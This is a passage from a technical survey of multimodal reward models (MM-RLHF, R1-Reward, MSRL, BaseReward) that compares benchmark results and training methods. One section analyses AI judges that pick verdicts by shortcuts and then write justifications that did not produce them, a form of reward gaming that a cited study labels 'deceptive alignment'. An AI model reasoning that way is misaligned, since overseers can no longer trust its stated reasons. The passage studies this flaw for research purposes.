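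Removing length from a reward model altogether is a risky remedy, because longer answers are sometimes better. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites experiments by Bu and colleagues in which two methods of weakening the link between length and score also lowered preference accuracy. On prompts where annotators favoured the longer answer, the failure rate more than doubled.

*One Bias After Another* (2026) offers a better test. It gives each mathematics question a short correct answer, an incorrect answer, and a correct answer padded to an average of 477 words. Padding doesn't affect correctness, so a reward model that ranks the incorrect answer above either correct one because of length has a clear fault. *VL-RewardBench* instead limits the effect of length by using reasoning pairs whose answers differ by less than 10% in word count.

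Prompted judges have similar weaknesses. The visual reasoning part of Multimodal RewardBench 2 includes pairs in which one answer contains an image and the other only text. On these pairs, GPT-5 agreed with annotators 88.2% of the time when they preferred the answer with an image, and 38.9% when they preferred the text-only answer. Hu and colleagues reported the two cases separately; an average would have hidden the difference.

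### Choosing among a policy's own answers

Best-of-N tests whether a reward model is useful for a particular policy. Li and colleagues sampled 16 answers per prompt from the 2B and 8B versions of Qwen3-VL and had their heads choose one. The prompts covered captions, two sets of exam-style questions, and 500 hard questions about photographs. These are the percentages of correct choices on the hard questions:

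| Method of choosing | Answers from 2B policy | Answers from 8B policy |
|---|---|---|
| No choice: the policy's single most direct answer | 68.4 | 64.8 |
| Most common answer | 73.6 | 66.8 |
| Answer that an untrained 2B model finds most probable | 71.4 | 76.0 |
| 2B head | 74.2 | 77.6 |
| 8B head | 76.2 | 74.0 |
| A perfect judge | 94.0 | 88.4 |

The 8B head is the better judge on the benchmark categories, but here it does better than the other head with only one of the two policies. The reliability of the policy's most common answer mattered more than the choice of head. The 8B policy was often wrong with high confidence, so any outside judge helped, and an untrained model did nearly as well as the heads. On the exam-style questions, where agreement between answers was a good sign of correctness, taking the most common answer beat the heads by 1.4 to 3.8 points.

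The heads trained on damaged captions did not reduce hallucination when used to choose captions, even though they could detect planted errors. When Li and colleagues changed a detail in one of the policy's captions, every scorer they tested ranked the original above the altered copy at least 93% of the time. The gap between the two scores was small compared with the spread of scores among 16 real captions, which differ in many ways. Low reward variance can't explain the failure, because best-of-N uses only the order of the scores.

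These results seem to conflict with the strong correlations reported elsewhere. *VL-RewardBench* reports correlations of 0.91 and 0.95 between benchmark accuracy and best-of-N results for six prompted judges, and Hu and colleagues found correlations above 0.8. Those judges ranged from small open models to GPT-4o or GPT-5, so greater general ability could raise both accuracy and best-of-N results. Li and colleagues compared heads much closer in ability, which differed mainly in network size and training pairs. A benchmark that separates strong judges from weak ones may still be a poor way to choose between similar ones.

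Razin and colleagues warn that a reward model's accuracy on a benchmark can mislead when the benchmark's answers differ from those of the policy being trained. Shang and colleagues found supporting evidence in text models. Accuracy on RewardBench 2, a general text benchmark, correlated negatively with the gains from reinforcement learning and predicted them much less well than accuracy on the training prompts did.

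### Learning from the policy's mistakes

The natural way to train a reward model to choose among a policy's answers is on pairs of that policy's successes and failures. Li and colleagues used verifiers to label the answers they had already sampled. The verifiers compared answers to questions with the known solutions and checked captions for objects that were not in the photograph. Pairing right and wrong answers to the same prompt gave 3,462 training pairs, 70% of them from questions.

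Choosing captions with a 2B head trained on these pairs lowered the share that mentioned an absent object from about 37%, the rate for the policy's single most direct caption, to about 32%. This drop of 5.1 points (95% confidence interval 3.1 to 7.1) is an average over two sets of photographs and both policies. Choosing with the 8B head trained on damaged captions had raised the share to about 40%. A perfect judge would have lowered it to about 8%, so the new head achieved roughly a sixth of the possible improvement.

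However, its accuracy on VL-RewardBench was lower, at 61.5% compared with 67.9% for the 2B head it replaced. Even on the hallucination pairs, accuracy fell from 76.9% to 68.8%. The benchmark's pairs contain other models' errors, many of them similar to the artificial edits, while the new head had learned to distinguish between good and bad answers produced by the policy in use.

The loss of accuracy may be avoidable. At 4B, Li and colleagues continued training an existing head on 2,400 verified pairs, and its VL-RewardBench score rose from 68.0% to 69.0%. They suggest combining both kinds of training pairs, or drawing benchmark pairs from the policy that the reward model will serve.

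A more serious limitation is that the same verifier labelled the captions and measured the improvement. It checks only for a fixed list of object types. "An animal rests on some furniture" names no absent object, but it describes the photograph less well than a caption that identifies the dog and the sofa. The result therefore shows that the captions falsely mentioned listed objects less often, but not whether they were as informative or more accurate in other respects. When the team left out all pairs from the second set of photographs, the head still cut hallucination there by 4.1 points. This shows transfer to new photographs, though the head had trained on captions from the first set.

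The method also helped to choose generated images. The team had the image generator Qwen-Image make 12 pictures for each of 160 difficult prompts. An object detector checked whether each picture had the right objects, numbers, colours and positions. A random choice passed 76.5% of the time, and a perfect judge would have reached 95.6%. The results relative to a random choice were:

- **2B head trained on damaged captions:** 6.5 points lower.
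- **Heads trained on images with a planted error:** 2.5 points higher. The team made these pairs by changing a detail in a prompt, such as a black motorcycle to a purple one, and generating both versions from the same random starting point.
- **CLIP, with no further training:** 3.0 points higher.
- **8B head trained on 3,000 pairs labelled by the detector:** 5.4 points higher, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.5 to 10.3.

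The interval barely excludes zero, and the lead over CLIP is too small to be reliable with 160 prompts. Here too, the detector produced both the training labels and the final measurement.

Better selection did not clearly carry over to training the policy. Li and colleagues used DPO to train the 2B policy on three sets of pairs made from its own answers. The 8B head picked the pairs in one set, verifiers labelled another, and the third paired answers at random. The captions changed as follows:

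| Pairs used for DPO | Captions with an absent object | Absent objects as a share of all objects mentioned | Average words |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.6% | 8.3% | 245 |
| Picked by the 8B head | 39.0% | 7.9% | 228 |
| Labelled by verifiers | 41.4% | 7.3% | 242 |
| Random | 41.2% | 8.2% | 245 |

Random pairs carry no information about which answer is better, yet training on them lowered the first measure by 3.4 points. The verified pairs did no better on that measure, though they did best on the second. The pairs picked by the head gave the lowest share of captions with an absent object, but they also shortened the captions by 7%, which leaves fewer chances for mistakes. With 500 captions, the 2.2-point difference from random pairs is within the noise. Accuracy on the exam-style questions changed by less than two points in every case. The team also fine-tuned Qwen-Image in seven ways,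 and the results of training on selected images were always within two points of those from randomly chosen images.

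## Writing a critique or reasoning before the verdict: MM-RLHF and R1-Reward

MM-RLHF-Reward (2025) writes a critique of one answer and then scores it, while R1-Reward (2025) compares two answers in writing and then picks the better one. Both beat a plain scalar model in their developers' own tests, but those results don't show whether the writing affects the verdict.

### Collecting annotators' reasons

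In *MM-RLHF*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) started with 10 million questions, mostly about images. They grouped similar images, sampled from every group, and ended up with about 30,000 questions, including 4,235 about videos and 1,999 about safety. Strong models of the time, such as GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Qwen2-VL-72B, answered them.

More than 50 annotators then spent two months rating and ranking the answers. They rated each answer for faithfulness to the image, helpfulness and ethics, ranked all the answers to each question, and gave reasons for both the ratings and the rankings. Every pair of answers with different ranks became a comparison, for a total of 120,000, or about four per question. Questions that called for long answers took more than eight minutes each on average. At that rate, the 9,575 such questions about images took nearly 1,300 hours.

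When all the answers to a question were equally bad, the annotator wrote a correct one. When they were all equally good, the annotator put a deliberate mistake into one of them. This kept every question usable, but a reward model may learn to recognise the inserted mistakes from the text alone, a risk that POVID also illustrates.

The team chose human annotators partly because models overlook faulty questions. One geometry problem didn't give enough information to find the requested side length. Two models calculated a length anyway, and GPT-4o, acting as annotator, ranked one of these wrong answers first. The human annotator pointed out that the problem had no solution.

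Annotators' notes tend to be brief, and training on them directly helped only a little. MM-RLHF therefore used GPT-4o to expand each note into a full critique, with instructions to keep the strengths and weaknesses the annotator had named and to avoid speculation. The prompt template includes the question, the answer and the note, but not the image. GPT-4o can therefore turn a note such as "there is no cat" into a fluent paragraph, but the paragraph contains no new evidence about the image.

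### Learning to write a critique and score it

The reward model starts from LLaVA-OneVision-7B, an open multimodal model, and has two output layers. The ordinary one writes a critique $c$ of answer $y$, and a new score head turns the prompt, answer and critique into a number. Each layer has its own loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{critique}} = -\sum_t \log \pi(c_t \mid x, y, c_{<t}), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{score}} = -\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w,c_w) - r(x,y_l,c_l)\big).$$

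The critique loss trains the model to reproduce the expanded human critique one token at a time. The score loss is the Bradley–Terry loss with a critique added to each input. Training minimises the sum of the two.

The score head is trained with the expanded human critiques as input, but in use it receives critiques that the model has written itself. Its training therefore doesn't include the kind of faulty critique it will later receive.

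To isolate the effect of the critique, Zhang and colleagues compared four versions on the 170 pairs of MM-RLHF-RewardBench. These are their accuracies in percent, with the stricter Acc+ in the last column:

| Version | Multiple choice | Long | Short | Safety | Video | All | Acc+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No critique | 90 | 70 | 79 | 69 | 70 | 75 | 50 |
| Trained on the annotators' notes | 83 | 92 | 68 | 69 | 80 | 79 | 57 |
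| Trained on expanded critiques | 93 | 100 | 71 | 66 | 92 | 85 | 67 |
| Same, but reading human critiques during the test | 100 | 100 | 100 | 69 | 92 | 93 | 87 |

Expanded critiques raised overall accuracy by 10 points, or about 17 pairs. The improvement came from long answers and videos, where there is more to check. On short answers, accuracy fell from 79% to 71%.

The last row is not a realistic target, because the annotators who wrote those critiques also ranked the answers, and their critiques often reveal which answer they preferred. The row does show that the score head uses the critique, since better critiques raised accuracy on short answers from 71% to 100%. On safety, human critiques made almost no difference, so the problem there seems to be the scoring rather than the critiques.

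Averaging the scores from several sampled critiques lowered accuracy. The team's explanation is that an occasional inaccurate critique spoils the average.

The model did much worse on unfamiliar data, scoring 50.2% overall on VL-RewardBench, which is no better than guessing and well below GPT-4o's 65.8%. A scalar model from *DT2IT-MRM*, trained on MM-RLHF pairs, scored higher on the project's own benchmark without writing critiques, so success there doesn't show that critiques are necessary. Comparisons with prompted judges on that benchmark are also unreliable, because GPT-4o's reported score is 74% in the MM-RLHF paper and 58% in the R1-Reward paper.

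### Using the score gap to adjust DPO

Zhang and colleagues used the reward model to adjust DPO training, not to replace the human labels. Let $m$ be how much more the training has raised the log-probability of the preferred answer than that of the other answer. The DPO loss for the pair is $-\log\sigma(\beta m)$, where $\beta$ is normally the same for every pair. Their variant, MM-DPO, makes it depend on the gap $\delta = r(y_w) - r(y_l)$ between the reward model's scores:

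$$\beta(\delta) = \beta_0\Big(1 + w\big(1 - e^{-k\delta}\big)\Big), \qquad \beta_0 = 0.1,\; w = k = 0.5.$$

A gap of 0.8 gives $\beta = 0.116$, and a gap of 3 gives 0.139. The team keeps $\beta$ between 0.1 and 0.15, so even a pair that the reward model ranks in the wrong order gets at least two thirds of the maximum $\beta$.

The size of the gradient with respect to $m$ is $\beta\,\sigma(-\beta m)$. At the start of training $m$ is zero, so a pair with $\beta = 0.15$ has a gradient 50% larger than one with $\beta = 0.1$. Once $m$ exceeds about 10, the pair with the larger $\beta$ has the smaller gradient, because $\sigma(-\beta m)$ shrinks faster as $m$ grows. A clear pair, which has a larger $\beta$, therefore changes the policy more at first, but its effect fades sooner.

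Training LLaVA-OneVision-7B on the new data with MM-DPO cut its average rate of unsafe behaviour from 40.2% to 13.9% and raised its win rate on WildVision, a test of conversation about images, from 15.2% to 37.2%. The model got slightly worse on high-resolution images. Most of these changes probably come from the human rankings, which supplied the training pairs, since the reward model changed only the pairs' weights.

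In a harder test, the policy wrote eight answers per question, the reward model ranked them, and DPO trained the policy on the resulting pairs. Better reward models helped slightly, but the results remained far behind those from the human-ranked pairs. The ranking may not be the only cause of this gap. The human-ranked answers came from much stronger models, while the small policy sometimes gave the same wrong answer to a difficult question all eight times.

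### R1-Reward: reinforcement learning for the judge

R1-Reward, by Zhang and colleagues, several of whom also worked on MM-RLHF, dropped the score head. The model sees the image, the question and two answers, writes a comparison, and ends with "1" or "2". Reinforcement learning rewards verdicts that match the preference label.

The training set contains about 200,000 pairs. Just over half are the image comparisons from MM-RLHF, and the rest come from four other datasets, including VLFeedback, POVID and RLAIF-V. The better answer comes first in half of the pairs, so the model can't gain by favouring one position.

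Training had two phases:

1. GPT-4o wrote a comparison for each pair, with up to three attempts to reach the labelled verdict. The team fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B on these comparisons to teach it the task and the output format.
2. The team kept the pairs for which GPT-4o had needed at least two attempts or had failed all three times, and used them for reinforcement learning.

The selection focuses training on close calls, but it may also raise the share of wrong labels. GPT-4o ran at temperature zero, which makes repeated attempts nearly identical, so many of the selected pairs are probably ones where it consistently disagreed with the label, and some of those labels will be wrong.

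The starting algorithm was Reinforce++, a relative of PPO that normalises advantages over a whole batch. When it was applied directly, training collapsed after about 150 steps, and the model wrote garbled text up to the length limit. Its replacement, StableReinforce, makes three changes.

#### Clipping before the exponential

PPO-style algorithms divide each token's probability under the current policy by its probability under the policy that sampled it. Programs usually store log-probabilities, so they calculate this ratio by subtracting one log-probability from the other and exponentiating the result. If a token's log-probability rises from −10 to −0.1, the ratio is $e^{9.9}$, or about 20,000.

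PPO is supposed to limit such jumps. It multiplies the advantage by the ratio and by a clipped ratio, capped at 1.2 for example, and takes the smaller product. With an advantage of +1, the products are 20,000 and 1.2, so the limit works. With an advantage of −1, they are −20,000 and −1.2, so PPO takes −20,000 and a single token produces a loss of 20,000.

StableReinforce first limits the difference in log-probabilities to about ±6.9, which keeps the ratio between 1/1,000 and 1,000. When the difference is beyond that limit, the capped value no longer depends on the model's parameters, so the token has no effect on the update. This prevents the crash but leaves the token's sudden rise uncorrected in that step.

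#### Dropping outlier advantages

Once the judge is usually right, normalisation exaggerates its rare mistakes. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a batch with 255 correct verdicts, each with a reward of 1, and one wrong verdict with a reward of 0. The mean is 0.996 and the standard deviation is 0.062, so the wrong verdict gets an advantage of −15.96. Each correct verdict gets 0.06, so the one mistake counts as much as all 255 correct verdicts combined.

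StableReinforce sets any advantage beyond ±3 to zero. In the example, this removes the only mistake in the batch and leaves 255 faint signals to continue as before. More generally, if rewards are 0 or 1 and a share $q$ of verdicts is wrong, a wrong verdict's advantage is

$$-\sqrt{\frac{1-q}{q}},$$

which falls below −3 when $q$ is less than 10%. Past 90% accuracy, then, the filter would discard every mistake. Selecting hard pairs makes this less likely, because the judge gets more of them wrong.

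#### Adding a referee

Even when training was stable, the judge sometimes concluded in its comparison that the second answer was better and then answered "1". The team added a referee, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which checks whether the comparison and the verdict agree. The reward became

$$R = R_{\text{result}}\,(1 + 0.5\,R_{\text{consistency}}) + 0.5\,R_{\text{format}},$$

where each term on the right is 1 for success and 0 for failure. Multiplying consistency by the result ensures that a consistent argument for the wrong answer earns nothing extra.

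### R1-Reward's results

The team also trained a scalar model and a critique-based model on the same 200,000 pairs, all from Qwen2.5-VL-7B. GPT-4o wrote the critiques for this comparison, so they may be less accurate than MM-RLHF's. These are the scores on VL-RewardBench:

| Reward model | General | Hallucination | Reasoning | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar | 56.7 | 56.0 | 48.7 | 56.4 |
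| Critique-based | 61.0 | 62.3 | 59.3 | 60.8 |
| R1-Reward, fine-tuning only | 59.9 | 72.3 | 60.0 | 64.8 |
| R1-Reward, full training | 63.8 | 85.7 | 64.8 | 71.9 |

Without the advantage filter, the overall score was 69.0, and without the early clipping it was 67.4. The team suggests that fine-tuning alone beat the critique-based model because R1-Reward sees both answers together, while the other two models score them separately. If so, part of the gain comes from comparing the answers rather than from reasoning about them. The scalar model's score is also low for its type. *BaseReward* later retested the designs on equal data.

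Reinforcement learning helped most with hallucination, adding 13 points. The training data make this category easier, since some of the benchmark's hallucination pairs come from POVID and others overlap with RLAIF-V. That can't be the whole explanation, because the scalar model learned from the same pairs and scored only 56.0.

Zhang and colleagues report relative gains of 8.4% on VL-RewardBench and 14.3% on Multimodal RewardBench over the previous best models. On Multimodal RewardBench, the score rose from 71.9 to 82.2, or 10.3 points, but the later re-run with both answer orders puts that result in serious doubt. On VL-RewardBench, the 8.4% appears to compare R1-Reward's 71.9 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 66.3. The same table lists Gemini 1.5 Pro at 67.2, and the gain over that score would be 7.0%, or 4.7 points. By macro average, R1-Reward leads the scalar model of Zang and colleagues by only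 71.4 to 70.0.

The overall score doesn't quite fit the category scores either. Hallucination pairs make up 60% of VL-RewardBench, so scores of 63.8, 85.7 and 64.8 should give about 77 overall. At least one of the published figures is probably wrong.

Sampling several comparisons and taking the majority verdict improved the results further:

| Benchmark | One verdict | Majority of 15 |
|---|---|---|
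| VL-RewardBench, overall | 71.9 | 76.5 |
| Multimodal RewardBench | 82.2 | 83.3 |
| MM-RLHF-RewardBench | 80.6 | 86.5 |

If each of the judge's votes independently had a 72% chance of being right on every pair, a majority vote of 15 would be right about 97% of the time. The actual figure is 76.5%, which implies that most of the judge's mistakes are systematic and that more votes won't fix them.

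For nearly 100% of pairs, at least one of the 15 verdicts was right. The team takes this as a sign that the model could classify every pair correctly, but there are only two possible verdicts, so 15 coin tosses would include the right one 99.997% of the time.

### Learning to judge from text first

Reinforcement learning needs many labelled pairs, and pairs with images are scarce. In *MSRL*, Wang and colleagues trained a judge mainly on text preferences, which are plentiful, and then transferred the skill to images and video. They used several sizes of InternVL3.5, an open multimodal model:

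1. **Text.** The model learned the format from 40,000 text comparisons with written reasons. Reinforcement learning on 400,000 further text pairs then rewarded verdicts that matched the labels. The part of the network that processes images stayed frozen.
2. **Captions.** The team took about 20,000 multimodal pairs and replaced each image or video with a caption by GPT-5. Reinforcement learning continued on these pairs, with some of the earlier text pairs mixed in so that the model did not forget what it had learned. A small extra reward encouraged it to identify the type of task first.
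3. **From captions to images.** The caption-trained judge wrote several comparisons for each pair. The team kept those that agreed with the majority verdict and chose the one in which the model was most confident. The model then learned to produce the caption and this comparison from the actual image.
4. **Images and video.** A last round of reinforcement learning used about 20,000 pairs with their original images and videos.

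As baselines, the team trained a scalar model and a generative model that gives a verdict without reasoning, using only multimodal pairs. The VL-RewardBench figures are macro averages, and those for Multimodal RewardBench are means of four category scores:

| Size and benchmark | Scalar | Generative | MSRL | MSRL, majority of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, VL-RewardBench | 61.2 | 60.5 | 69.7 | 71.1 |
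| 8B, VL-RewardBench | 64.3 | 66.6 | 75.9 | 77.5 |
| 4B, Multimodal RewardBench | 71.2 | 69.3 | 73.9 | 74.9 |
| 8B, Multimodal RewardBench | 74.9 | 76.2 | 80.5 | 81.3 |

The team also reports gains for 1B and 14B models. On four further tests of image generation, video understanding and video generation, the 8B model averaged 80.7, compared with 74.3 for the generative baseline.

Removing the text stage lowered the 8B model's score on VL-RewardBench from 75.9 to 68.8. The score fell only to 72.6 without the final stage, still 6 points above the generative baseline. Much of the judge's ability can therefore come from text. Which skills transfer is less clear. At 8B, scores on general questions improved most over the generative baseline, by 18 points, while scores on hallucination questions improved by less than 4. At 4B, scores on hallucination questions improved most, by 15 points.

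MSRL differs from the baselines in several ways at once: it reasons before its verdict, learns by reinforcement, and uses hundreds of thousands of additional text labels. It required no new multimodal labels, but the comparison doesn't show how well a scalar model would do with the same text data.

### Whether the reasoning supports the verdict

R1-Reward and MSRL both learn mainly from a binary label, as a scalar model does. A judge could find a shortcut that predicts the label, such as length, and write a comparison that has little to do with its choice. The contradictions that Zhang and colleagues observed show that this can happen. They attribute these contradictions to the reward, which reinforced poor reasoning whenever the verdict was right.

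Their referee reduces the incentive for contradictions but doesn't remove it. A correct, well-formatted verdict earns 2.0 if the comparison supports it and 1.5 if the comparison contradicts it. A wrong verdict earns 0.5 in either case. Suppose the comparison favours one answer and a shortcut favours the other. If the shortcut is right in a share $p$ of such cases, following it earns $0.5 + p$ on average, while following the comparison earns $0.5 + 1.5(1-p)$. The shortcut earns more on average when $p$ is above 60%, whereas without the referee the threshold would be 50%.

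The judge can score even higher by choosing with the shortcut and then writing an argument for that choice, which earns the full 2.0 when the choice is right. The referee can't detect this. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) points out that a reward model with access only to the text cannot distinguish genuine reasoning from a justification written afterwards.

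A comparison can also agree with its verdict and still make no sense. Wang and colleagues illustrate MSRL with a question about what protects a building from the people outside. Both answers name a barrier. The judge describes the building in the photograph as historic, then faults the second answer for assuming that it is. The judge also notes that the first answer speculates about construction work, then prefers that answer for avoiding unnecessary assumptions. The comparison and the verdict both choose the first answer, so a check for agreement between them would not catch these contradictions.

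Two studies of text-only judges measured how common such flaws are. The first, *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), compared judges' critiques with those of human annotators. When Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the right answer, its critique was flawed 26% of the time. The figure was 34% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44% for a 7-billion-parameter judge trained to reason. On mathematics problems, correct answers with invalid reasoning were very rare.

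The difference comes from the number of possible answers. Suppose a judge finds the real flaw in 60% of pairs and guesses on the rest. Half of the guesses will be right, so the judge will be right 80% of the time, and a quarter of its correct verdicts will be guesses. A guess at the answer to an open-ended mathematics problem almost never succeeds, so a correct answer there is good evidence of sound reasoning. The measured rates may be somewhat too high, because a valid criticism that the annotator didn't mention can count as a flaw.

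Models assess critiques poorly without a human critique for comparison. On 49 critiques the team had checked by hand, Gemini 2.5 Pro judged 73% correctly by itself and 92% when it compared their main points with those of a human critique. GPT-5-mini's accuracy rose from 49% to 86%. Rewarding the judge for matching both the label and the main points of human critiques made its verdicts more accurate than rewarding it for matching the label alone.

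The other study, *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), shows how training on verdicts changes the reasoning. The team split annotators' explanations into separate reasons and measured what share of them a judge also gave, matching each of the judge's reasons to at most one human reason. The best of 19 models recovered only about 40%. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini chose the right answer about equally often, but o3-mini recovered roughly half as many of the human reasons as o3.

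In one example, a user asked for advertisements with a 100-character limit. Both models correctly preferred the second answer. o3 wrote that the first answer broke the limit and left out the product's name. The smaller model listed as strengths the second answer's emoji and a heading that claimed to respect the limit, but didn't check whether the answer met it.

The team then trained judges with GRPO in two ways. One reward depended only on the verdict. The other multiplied the verdict reward by a score for matching the human reasons, with extra credit for listing the matching reasons first:

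| Measure | Before training | Verdict only | Verdict and reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human reasons recovered, general tasks | 25.1% | 21.1% | 37.2% |
| Human reasons recovered, creative writing | 23.9% | 16.8% | 25.3% |
| Reasons that praise one answer without comparing it | 17.8% | 62.0% | 0.05% |

Training a judge on verdicts alone made its reasons worse. It increasingly gave vague reasons, such as that one answer was more detailed, even though it matched the training labels about as well as a judge that was also rewarded for its reasons. The reward for reasons also improved verdicts on new data, raising a 30-billion-parameter judge's average score on two text benchmarks from 80.3% to 84.6%. Rewarding only the reasons failed because the judge then gave verdicts that contradicted them.

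*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* uses the term "deceptive alignment" for right verdicts with wrong reasons, though nothing in the experiments suggests an intention to deceive. A simpler explanation is that careful checking takes effort and a binary label barely rewards it. Multimodal models that answer questions show a similar pattern. *SAIL-RL* (2025) reports that rewarding only the answer led to a "reasoning collapse" late in training. Adding a reward for the reasoning kept the reasoning consistent with the answer and raised scores on four mathematics and logic tests by 1.6 to 3.2 points.

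Even if a model's reasons match human ones, they may not have produced its verdict. A more direct test is to change the written reasons and see whether the verdict changes. MM-RLHF's ablation comes close to this because replacing the model's critiques with human ones changed many of the scores for short answers. The R1-Reward and MSRL papers report no comparable test.

Another indirect test is to switch the reasoning off. *Multi-Crit* (2025) did this with multimodal judges and found that reasoning clearly helped models with 8 billion parameters. At about 30 billion parameters, InternVL3.5 did not improve significantly with reasoning, while Qwen3-VL got better at judging reasoning problems but slightly worse at judging open-ended answers. *MCJudgeBench* (2026) tests whether judges can tell which of several constraints an answer meets. It found that reasoning made them more accurate but not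 always more consistent.

The benefit of reasoning before the verdict probably depends on whether a judgement requires working something out or just looking. *Look Light, Think Heavy* (2026) found that written reasoning had little effect, or even a negative one, when multimodal models answered questions about perception. Checking a calculation in a chart may take several steps, but written reasoning doesn't help a judge that failed to see a cat in the image.

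A judge that gives poor reasons can still be useful for training. In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, Wang and colleagues used each of their two 30-billion-parameter judges to train a text policy and tested it on Arena-Hard v2. On creative writing, the policy's score rose from 41.1 to 62.0 with the judge trained only on verdicts, and to 69.1 with the judge also trained on reasons. On hard prompts, it rose from 12.6 to 19.1 with the first judge and 21.2 with the second, a difference within the margin of error. The verdict-only judge, whose reasoning had deteriorated, produced about three quarters of the other judge's improvement on both parts of the test.

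## Scalar, critique and generative reward models compared on the same data: BaseReward

*BaseReward*, released in September 2025 and later published at ICLR, trained the main reward model designs on the same preference pairs. Yi-Fan Zhang, who led the study, was also the first author of MM-RLHF and R1-Reward. Zhang had already built a reward model that writes critiques and another that reasons, but chose a plain scalar one with the new team.

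### One network and 200,000 pairs

Every design started from Qwen2.5-VL-7B and learned from the 200,000 pairs behind R1-Reward. GPT-4o wrote the critiques and the reasoning that some designs needed as examples. The team also tested a generative model that answers only "1" or "2", a method from ByteDance's Seed-1.5-VL. These are the average accuracies in percent, with every category counting equally:

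| Design | VL-RewardBench | Multimodal RewardBench |
|---|---|---|
| Scalar | 75.6 | 64.5 |
| Critique-based | 62.8 | 63.9 |
| Generative, bare verdict, no training | 53.1 | 64.4 |
| Generative, bare verdict | 73.1 | 69.3 |
| Generative with reasoning, fine-tuning only | 64.1 | 72.5 |
| Generative with reasoning, full training (R1-Reward) | 71.4 | 82.2 |

On VL-RewardBench, the scalar model came first and the bare-verdict model second. After fine-tuning, the reasoning model, R1-Reward, was 9 points behind the bare-verdict model, and reinforcement learning closed most of that gap. Zhang and colleagues used reinforcement learning only on R1-Reward, for five passes over the harder pairs, so the comparison uses the same pairs for every model but different amounts of training.

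On Multimodal RewardBench, R1-Reward leads the scalar model by 17.7 points, mostly because of two of the seven categories:

| Category | Scalar | Bare verdict, no training | Reasoning, fine-tuning only | R1-Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 42.9 | 77.6 | 95.7 | 99.6 |
| Coding | 49.3 | 59.6 | 57.4 | 79.6 |
| Mean of the other five | 71.9 | 62.7 | 70.9 | 79.2 |

Safety contributes 8.1 points to the gap and coding 4.3. R1-Reward, the reasoning model, leads by 7.3 points on the other five categories. It gained all of that lead during reinforcement learning, before which it was one point behind the scalar model.

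R1-Reward's category scores are identical to those in its own paper, so BaseReward probably reused them. The doubts about the original 82.2 therefore apply here too.

### Safety, coding and missing data

*BaseReward* suggests that the reasoning model's lead in safety and coding may come from knowledge already in the network, and that a scalar model could catch up if it were trained on pairs covering these subjects. A generative model with no training on the preference pairs beat the trained scalar model in both categories, which gives this idea some support. A generative model keeps its output layer from pretraining, while a scalar model's new score head has to learn from the pairs which features matter.

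The team's data experiments support this for safety. A scalar model trained only on MMPR's 2 million multimodal pairs scored 97.7%, and one trained only on Tulu-3's 65,000 text pairs scored 94.7%. The gap is easy to close because the preferred answer in the safety pairs that Yasunaga and colleagues released is always "unclear".

The coding results are harder to explain this way. The best coding score from any single dataset was 57.2%, and the final model reached only 50.3%. The team attributes this to a lack of coding pairs, although one of its text datasets included data from SWE-Arena, a site where people compare models on programming tasks. The untrained model's knowledge accounts for 10 points of the 30-point gap between the scalar model and R1-Reward. Reinforcement learning added 22 points to the reasoning model's coding score, which suggests that working through the code helped, if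 R1-Reward's figures are reliable.

A direct test would add coding pairs to the original 200,000, retrain both models on the larger set and evaluate them with the answers in both orders. The scalar model should also get extra passes over the hard pairs, to match R1-Reward's training. If the scalar model still trailed on code, R1-Reward's written reasoning would probably explain the gap.

Even then, scalar models might be worth keeping. *Learning Latent Reasoning Traces for Scalar Reward Models End-to-End* (2026), a study of text models, jointly trains a reasoning generator and a scalar model that uses its output. On reasoning tasks, the combination predicted preferences better than generative reward models did.

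The team attributes the critique-based model's weak results to GPT-4o's critiques, noting that the original MM-RLHF-Reward was trained on human critiques and did slightly better. The original did score higher on Multimodal RewardBench (67.1% against 63.9%), but it scored lower on VL-RewardBench (51.0% against 62.8%). The two models also started from different networks and were trained on different pairs, so neither result isolates the effect of critique quality.

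### How much the ranking depends on tuning

The R1-Reward paper compared the two models using the same network and pairs, and reported a macro average on VL-RewardBench of 53.8% for the scalar model and 60.9% for the critique-based model. In the later study, the critique-based model hardly improved, while the scalar model gained 22 points, which is more than the difference between any two of the trained designs there.

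The score head explains only part of the improvement. The team compared several heads on VL-RewardBench:

| Score head | Macro average |
|---|---|
| One linear layer | 70.3 |
| Two layers, nothing between them | 71.0 |
| Two layers with SiLU, a smooth nonlinear function, between them | 75.6 |
| Three layers with SiLU | 70.8 |
| Four layers with SiLU | 68.6 |

Zhang and colleagues' earlier scalar model also had a two-layer head, and even the model with the worst head here scores 15 points higher. Settings other than the head, perhaps the learning rate, probably account for most of the difference.

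The team chose the head using the same benchmarks it then used to compare designs. With an ordinary linear head, the scalar model would have finished behind both R1-Reward and the bare-verdict model. Yang and colleagues found that the choice of head made much less difference on another network, where a linear head averaged 64.0% over six benchmarks and a two-layer head with SiLU averaged 64.8%. In the MSRL baselines of Wang and colleagues, neither the scalar nor the bare-verdict model was consistently ahead. Scalar models are therefore competitive on these benchmarks, but the evidence doesn't show that they are better.

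*BaseReward* also tried to reduce the bias towards long answers by dividing each score by the logarithm of the answer's length. This did not improve accuracy, possibly because the division moves negative scores closer to zero, so it favours longer answers among those with negative scores.

### The final model and its 2.8 million pairs

The final model, also called BaseReward, has the two-layer head and was trained on 2.8 million pairs from seven datasets. It scores 82.2% overall on VL-RewardBench, against 71.9% for R1-Reward. This comparison doesn't separate the effect of design from that of data, because BaseReward was trained on 14 times as many pairs.

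BaseReward's macro average was 80.9, against 71.4 for R1-Reward. Roughly 4 points of that gap were present when the scalar model was trained on R1-Reward's pairs, and the other 5 came with the extra data. The team did not train a reasoning model on the larger set, so it's unclear how much the extra data would have helped one. *PaTaRM* (2025), a study of text models, concludes that scalar models need especially large amounts of data to reach their best accuracy.

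BaseReward's extra data also includes more of RLAIF-V, which overlaps with VL-RewardBench. BaseReward was trained on the full dataset and R1-Reward on only a sample. A scalar model trained on RLAIF-V alone scored 92.4% on hallucination pairs but 55.4% on reasoning pairs.

Four of the seven datasets contain only text. To see what each dataset contributes, the team trained a separate scalar model on each:

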